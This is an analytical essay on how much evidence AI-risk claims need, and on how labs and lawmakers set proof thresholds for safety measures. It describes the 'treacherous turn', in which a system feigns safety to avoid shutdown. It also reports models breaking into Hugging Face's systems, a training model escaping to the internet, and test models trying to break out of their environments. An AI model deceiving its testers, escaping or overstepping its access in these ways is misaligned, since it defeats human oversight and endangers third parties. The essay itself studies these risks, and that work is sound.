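The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of 8% means odds of 8 to 92, or 1 to 11.5, so reaching even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.5. Starting from a prior of one in 100,000, it takes a ratio of about 100,000. The table applies the same calculation to Karnofsky's forecasts, using Davidson's figures as priors.

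| Claim | Prior | Estimate to reach | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | 50% | 11.5 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 176 |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 100,000 | 15% | about 18,000 |

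Karnofsky's claim about 2036 needs almost no evidence beyond Davidson's prior, because "more than 10%" is modest. A critic who demands overwhelming proof of it has probably misread "more than 10%" as "more likely than not".

The prior can determine the outcome of a debate. Suppose two people see the same four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if some claim is true than if it is false. The combined likelihood ratio is 16. Someone who started at 8% ends up at 58% and can say the claim is probably true, while someone who started at one in 100,000 ends up at about one in 6,000 and can say it is still absurd. Neither has misread the evidence, and the second person would need 17 such pieces in total to reach even odds.

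Here, though, the two priors belong to different claims. Counting centuries gives a prior for "this is the most important century", so a sceptic who uses it directly against "people will build superintelligence by 2040" has swapped one claim for another. The claims are connected, because superintelligence might make a century the most important. Karnofsky thinks that if transformative AI arrives this century, there is at least a 25% chance that it will soon displace people as the main force in events and that whatever replaces them will be able to found a lasting galactic civilisation. Multiplying that by Davidson's 20% by 2100 gives at least a 5% chance that this century is the most important. A sceptic who insists on one in 1,000 has to reject one of those figures. If she accepts the 20%, she can give AI no more than a 0.5% chance of making this the most important century if it arrives.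 She and Karnofsky then disagree about what AI would do, and she could say so without counting centuries.

These priors also go out of date. If nobody has built artificial general intelligence by late 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure, with ten years left before 2036. The simple rule then gives 10/81, or about 12%, down from 19% in 2021. Davidson's report also measured effort by researchers' time and by computing power, and both have grown so fast that the years since 2021 may account for a large share of all the effort ever made. More importantly, he deliberately left out how well AI works, so a sceptic who quotes his 8% in 2026 still has to weigh the progress since 2021 against it.

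### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used this slogan about AI in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. The September 2026 version of the paper by Koçak and colleagues includes their language models' reconstruction of his reasoning. In it, he concludes that the arguments for existential risk from superintelligence are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern. Three of its premises carry most of the weight:

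- The arguments lack testable hypotheses, predictive models or any way to prove them wrong.
- They contradict themselves, because they imagine machines that are capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail them.
- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

To use the slogan, Andreessen also needs the premise that the claim about AI is extraordinary, and the models marked that one as unstated.

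The slogan is correct if it means that a claim with a lower prior needs evidence with a higher likelihood ratio. But ordinary evidence can have a very high ratio. Before a stranger tells you her ten-digit phone number, the chance that it is any particular number is about one in 10 billion. Yet when she reads it out, you believe her. If that is her number, there is perhaps a 99% chance that she would have said it. If it isn't, she would have had to make a mistake and also land on exactly that number, which has about one chance in a trillion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a trillion, which is enough to make you 99% sure that the number is right.

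Arguments about superintelligence rarely have ratios like that. In the 1960s people wrote persuasive essays about machines that would outthink us, and they would presumably be writing them now whether or not such machines were coming. So if the prior is tiny, the slogan is a serious objection.

Andreessen needs a reason to think the probability that AI will destroy humanity is tiny. "Extraordinary" can mean improbable, momentous or unfamiliar, but only improbable claims need extraordinary evidence. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is momentous, and it describes something that has never happened. But building a machine far more capable than people and controlling it indefinitely would be just as new, so a lack of precedent can't make only the first claim extraordinary. Splitting the probability evenly between "we survive" and "we don't" doesn't help either, because the result depends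 on how the outcomes are divided. Someone who lists four outcomes, only one of them fatal, gets 25% by the same method.

The slogan about extraordinary proof also has to be applied to a specific claim. It is fair to apply it to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of what would happen if anyone built superintelligence. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a different claim, and someone who demands extraordinary proof of it seems to be thinking of a higher probability.

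The charge of contradiction is meant to show that the story isn't plausible. It would work against a story that needed one machine to be both brilliant and too stupid to understand its instructions, but most versions don't need that. The usual worry is about a machine that understands what people want and still pursues its own goals, just as a lawyer can understand what a client wants and still pursue her own interests. People can separately test some steps in Yudkowsky's own account, such as whether an AI system can find security flaws or deceive the people running it. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two men to whether the arguments have testable content and whether the story of an escape is coherent.

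Even if Andreessen were right on every count, he would establish only his reconstructed conclusion, that the arguments are unfounded. That would be a reason not to accept them, but it would not by itself provide an estimate of the risk.

### Evidence that would be too dangerous to collect

The most direct way to test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but argue that we shouldn't test it unless we are already confident that it is false. They add that even indirect tests usually require more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if there is any.

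So they ask whether a theoretical model could settle the matter. They imagine two people arguing about a rocket. Alice has pointed hers straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before it gets there. A rough model could settle this, but not one in which the Moon stands still. In the same way, a model of AI can leave a lot out, but it has to include everything that the argument for extinction depends on. Kovarik and colleagues list what that means:

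- The model can't treat "harm" or "happiness" as basic ingredients, because part of the argument is that nobody can define such things exactly.
- The AI must be able to take apart almost anything around it.
- Some outcome must stand for human extinction. (A crash in a boat-racing game doesn't count.)
- The AI must have some way around its restrictions, such as working through people, copying itself, tampering with whatever holds it, or doing something that its designers didn't foresee.

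For a rigorous answer, experts would also have to find a strategy for the AI in the model and prove that it was close to the best. They can do this for toy problems and some kinds of poker, but those lack most of the features on the list. A perfect simulation of the real world would have them all, but nobody could solve it. Since each feature makes a model harder to solve, Kovarik and colleagues think that present scientific methods might be unable to assess the danger of extinction from AI, whether or not it is real.

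They have made this plausible without proving it. Nobody has shown that every model with these features is too hard to solve, and they themselves suggest that researchers might split the problem into parts and model each one. Their hypothesis also concerns AI of unlimited power, which may be unachievable. A sceptic could accept the hypothesis and still expect people to keep control of every AI that anyone builds.

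If they are right, however, we should expect no rigorous proof of the danger even if it is real. A sceptic who cites the lack of proof as a sign of safety is then mistaken, and so is a worried person who treats the difficulty of testing as sinister. Both have to rely on their priors and on weaker evidence.

### A machine that could pretend to be safe

Some of the available evidence might be misleading. Bostrom has described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being switched off, and then behaves badly once it is too strong for people to stop. In 2015 Danaher compared this idea to sceptical theism, a reply to the argument that the world's suffering is evidence against the existence of a good God. Sceptical theists say that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, so our failure to see a good reason for some suffering doesn't show that there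 isn't one. Someone who believes in the treacherous turn can similarly say that a machine's good behaviour doesn't show that it is safe.

Critics of sceptical theism complain that it undermines too much. If God may have hidden reasons for anything, then for all we know God has a good reason to deceive us about the past, or to allow the suffering we are about to prevent. Danaher thought the argument about AI might have a similar problem. He thought this might show that the argument is absurd, because no test of any machine could ever reassure us, or it might be one more reason to keep such machines from existing. He concluded that people in this debate need to settle what kind of possibility an argument about superintelligence has to establish.

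The argument about AI starts with a claim about possibility, "a dangerous machine could pretend to be safe", and concludes that "its good behaviour is no evidence of safety". That conclusion follows only if a dangerous machine would be certain to pretend, and to do it perfectly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous, and the system then passes 30 independent safety tests. A safe system always passes, and a dangerous one that doesn't pretend has a 10% chance of failing each test.

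| Chance that a dangerous system would pretend perfectly | Chance of danger after 30 passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% |

If there is an even chance of perfect pretence, the tests are much less reassuring than they look, but they still cut the estimate from 20% to 12%. They are useless only in the bottom row. A sceptic who relies on good behaviour therefore has to argue that pretence is unlikely or that testers would catch it. A worried person who dismisses good behaviour altogether has to argue that pretence is likely and that testers would miss it.

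Both of them have more evidence to draw on than theologians do. Developers can study earlier systems that are too weak to pretend well. They can compare how a system behaves with and without signs that someone is watching, and they can look for traces of deception in its internal workings. None of these methods is reliable yet, but each has some chance of exposing a machine that passes the ordinary tests.

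### What would count as evidence for either side

An observation supports one side only if it is more likely when that side is right than when the other is. This is easy to misjudge afterwards, so it helps if both sides say beforehand what they expect to observe.

Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance that people would lose control of superintelligence at 50%, and a sceptic puts it at 2%. They are waiting to see whether a safety method that works on present AI systems will fail on the next generation. They agree that the method has a 50% chance of failing if people would eventually lose control, and a 10% chance if people would keep control.

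| | Before | If the method fails | If it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 50% | 83% | 36% |
| Sceptic | 2% | 9% | 1.1% |

They will still disagree whatever happens, but the outcome could weaken either side's case. If they can't agree on the 50% and the 10%, they have at least narrowed their disagreement to how much we can learn about a superintelligence from the next generation.

Economic growth is a possible test of whether anyone will build superintelligence soon. Sceptics who say rapid growth would have to come first should raise their estimates if growth in rich countries doubles. People who expect superintelligence within a few years should lower theirs if AI takes over much of the work of research and growth does not change.

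Each side can also make itself immune to evidence. Some sceptics say that nothing about present systems bears on superintelligence, because it will use entirely different technology. They can then dismiss every alarming experiment, but they can't turn round and cite well-behaved chatbots as a reason for calm. Some worried people treat every failure as a warning and every success as pretence. The rules of probability don't allow that, because an estimate made before a test has to equal the average of the estimates that would follow each result, weighted by how likely the results are. The worried researcher expects the method to fail with a probability of 30%, and

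0.3 × 83% + 0.7 × 36% ≈ 50%

If a failed test would raise her estimate, then a passed test has to lower it, even if only slightly.

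## Levels of proof in safety rules for new technology

Officials who have to approve or ban a product can't wait for sceptics and worried researchers to settle a disagreement that may last years. Lawmakers and companies therefore often decide in advance how strong a claim of danger must be before somebody has to act, and who must supply the proof.

### Precaution

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, more than 170 governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The declaration does not specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat, and a government can still justify inaction on other grounds, such as cost.

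In 2005, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology proposed a duty to act whenever human activities may lead to morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Harm counts as unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. The commission wanted plausibility to be judged by scientific analysis, so a bare possibility would not be enough.

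European judges drew a similar line in *Pfizer v Council* (2002). In 1998 the Council of the European Union had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health, but the court upheld the ban. It held that the Council couldn't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk but could act before there was full proof if the available science adequately supported the fear. The judges added that zero risk doesn't exist, because nobody can prove scientifically that antibiotics in feed carry no present or future danger. Under this ruling, officials must assess the science before they ban something, and a company challenging the ban must then show that the officials made an obvious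 mistake.

The philosophers John Weckert and James Moor took a similar position on nanotechnology in 2007 by limiting precaution to "credible" threats. Roache objected that this can be less cautious than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, although people usually adopt precaution to be more cautious. Suppose a disaster would cost £1 trillion and has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring. The expected loss is £100 million, so cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to that much to prevent it, while someone who dismissed the threat as not credible would spend nothing.

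Her objection works if "credible" means "fairly likely". But Weckert and Moor could reply that a threat is credible when there are good grounds for the one-in-10,000 figure, even though it is low. If there are no good grounds for any figure, there is no reliable probability to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

### The triggers in OpenAI's framework

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have written rules of this kind for themselves. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company commits itself to different actions as the evidence of danger grows:

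| What OpenAI does | What triggers it | Level of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks a kind of risk | Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm | Plausible |
| Tests a model | The model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold | Some probability, no figure |
| Starts work on safeguards | The model "appears likely" to cross the threshold | Probable, no figure |
| Requires the safeguards | OpenAI judges that the model has crossed it or, for the higher of its two thresholds, forecasts that it will | Accepted as true, or probable |
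| Loosens safeguards because a rival has released a similar model without them | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened | Close to certain |

In the first row, "plausible" means that somebody can describe a route to the harm, while in the second it describes how likely a model is to reach a threshold. The stricter standard in the last row makes sense because mistakenly loosening safeguards could do far more harm than mistakenly starting work on them.

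Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be measurable and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore covers only specific, named things that might go wrong. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, including a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and undermine its safeguards. It promises mainly research on these dangers, which people can describe but can't yet measure, although it also demands extra evidence about them when a model is dangerous in other ways.

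OpenAI tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new one with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. The length of the halt therefore depended partly on how fast the company could write its own standards, though it also promised to have sufficient safeguards in place during development.

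### When developers "cannot rule out" a danger

Anthropic was the first to strengthen protections for a major release without proof that the model needed them. Its policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these protections when its latest model did not yet need them, because it believed that future models were increasingly likely to. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 passed the threshold, but could not rule it out.

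The claim was one of epistemic possibility, and the required response was moderate. Anthropic made the model harder to misuse for such weapons and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal before releasing the model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI made the same kind of claim about GPT-6 Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The framework requires extra safeguards during development once a model has reached that level or OpenAI forecasts that it will. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than a forecast, but OpenAI acted on it. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

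Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment (that the model does what its developers intend). The tighter security had significantly delayed research, and the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covered. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

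On 1 September OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

The stronger claim required safeguards against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions, during development as well as after release. OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. OpenAI therefore imposed its strictest pauses when it only couldn't rule out the danger, and resumed work as it became surer that the model was dangerous. This is consistent if the safeguards had improved enough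 in the meantime, so the case for resuming work depends entirely on the claim about the safeguards.

The evidence for that claim was weaker, because a model that passes one test may still fail the next, whereas a working attack proves that a model can attack. In a set of tests designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, so about one request in twelve still got past this layer. In another test, OpenAI gave both models a very hard task and the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving it. The previous model tried to break in in 56% of cases and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of temptation in a simulated setting.

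A Critical rating did not prevent release. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. In November it released a specialised model with the same rating to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Astra might already have reached that level by then.

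### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make this argument before using the system. A gap in the argument is reason enough to withhold approval, so a critic doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. The public inquiry recommended that operators write a safety case for every platform and submit it to a regulator, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

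An AI developer might start with the claim "this model will not cause severe harm while our staff use it." OpenAI's framework lists some possible arguments for such a claim: the model isn't capable of causing the harm, it reliably follows instructions that exclude the harm, people and monitoring software would stop it in time, or it has no access to the systems it would need. The developer then has to provide evidence for each part of the argument it uses.

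Incapability is the easiest of these arguments to defend, and OpenAI relied on it until 2025, writing that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Nobody can make that argument about cyberattacks by Astra, so a safety case for Astra has to depend on the model's behaviour and the barriers around it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with more dangerous capabilities.

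A safety case doesn't have to reach certainty. Researchers at Anthropic think a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Such a limit is only as reliable as the argument for it, as with the limits in safety reports on particle colliders.

The developer can also write a bad safety case if nobody independent checks it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork. They assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years, although the safety case was supposed to establish that it was safe.

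On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a gap in the company's network controls, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, in late September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before they continue training their most capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that this would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

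By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that this slowed its releases. Its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee these decisions, so the company still largely judges its own safety cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

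### A statute and a call for a ban

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a company can tell whether it is covered without judging how dangerous its model is. The Act places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model escaping its developer's control.

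"Foreseeable and material" is a stronger standard than "possible", but lawmakers attached no number to it. The Act can apply to much smaller harms than OpenAI's own framework, which starts at thousands of casualties, but it requires less once it applies. A developer has to publish its methods and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need the state's permission to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the Act's definitions for the part of the company's safety work that the Act covers.

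In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for far more proof in a public statement. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. A developer's own safety case would not be enough unless scientists in general accepted it. They would also have to agree that superintelligence will be safe, not just that it probably will be.

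Forecasters' estimates of the danger differ by factors of thousands, so the consensus needed to lift the ban looks distant. If Kovarik and colleagues are right that current methods might be unable to assess the risk of extinction, the ban could continue even if superintelligence would in fact be safe. The signatories can accept that outcome and still say that nobody should take the risk without knowing how large it is. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders goes further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as a permanent ban, which would mean that no level of proof could lift it.

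Amodei, the head of Anthropic, starts from the opposite default. In the essay that Common Dreams quotes, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if he and the signatories agreed on all the evidence and probabilities, he would continue carefully while the evidence was inconclusive, whereas they would wait.

### Is "cannot rule out" too low a bar?

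Critics of this trigger can argue that no developer could ever satisfy it, because it requires ruling out every danger, and the judges in the Pfizer case held that zero risk can't be shown even for an antibiotic. They can add that useful work stops in the meantime. OpenAI expected Astra's safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work defending computer systems against attack.

The objection is right about an unlimited demand to rule out danger, but the companies used a narrower one. Anthropic asked whether a model could give a particular kind of help with weapons, and it had been able to rule that out for earlier models. It released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but without Opus 4's stronger protections. "Cannot rule out" meant that tests which had clearly ruled out this ability in earlier models no longer did, which is much more than a bare possibility. A developer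 also doesn't have to keep meeting the demand if it can add safeguards and proceed. The objection is strongest against a ban that only a proof of safety could end.

Defenders of a low bar can also appeal to irreversible harm. Suppose that releasing an AI system now would be worth £10 billion if it is safe, and that there is a 5% chance that it isn't. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to £9 billion but would show for certain whether the system is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × £9 billion, or £8.55 billion. If people could switch off a dangerous system after £5 billion of damage, releasing it now would be worth

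0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = £9.25 billion

and they should go ahead. But if nobody could switch it off and the damage reached £500 billion, releasing it now would be worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −£15.5 billion

and they should wait. The argument assumes that people learn something by waiting. If they know no more after a year, they face the same choice with a smaller benefit. Delay can be irreversible too, for anyone who dies before a cure arrives.

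Others would require the people who want a restriction to prove that it is needed. Anyone can easily name a danger, but a company may need months to answer it, and the people who would have benefited from a blocked product rarely learn what they missed. A rule may also hold back only those who obey it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying that China could catch up.

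American law has put the burden of proof on officials in some areas. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the government hadn't shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. The leading opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well call the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

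Officials can sometimes meet such a standard for chemicals because they can count the people who fell ill, but even then it can be too demanding. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years on a ban on asbestos, which had killed many thousands of people, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The agency didn't ban the last type still in use until 2024. Superintelligence has no past victims to count, so a government held to the same standard probably couldn't act until after the first disaster.

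The burden of proof could instead vary with the measure, as with Price's low standard. Weak evidence could be enough to require monitoring, which a developer can switch off at modest cost, but not enough to justify a permanent ban.

### Proposals at the end of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI both proposed rules that would put the burden of proof on developers. Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models. The law would also allow training or release to be blocked if a model's abilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safety. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build a more capable one. By the argument from irreversible harm, that delay is justified only if people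 learn enough about the model in the meantime.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model passed each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce this. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures it has published. A developer could then choose the measurements that determine when it must demonstrate its safeguards.

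Neither proposal was law at the start of December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

Even a mandatory test can leave the burden of proof on the public if the test runs late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) comments on a proposed American framework that would require a federal agency to evaluate each model before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. OpenAI's internal rule for serious security alerts has the opposite default. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause whatever the model is doing.
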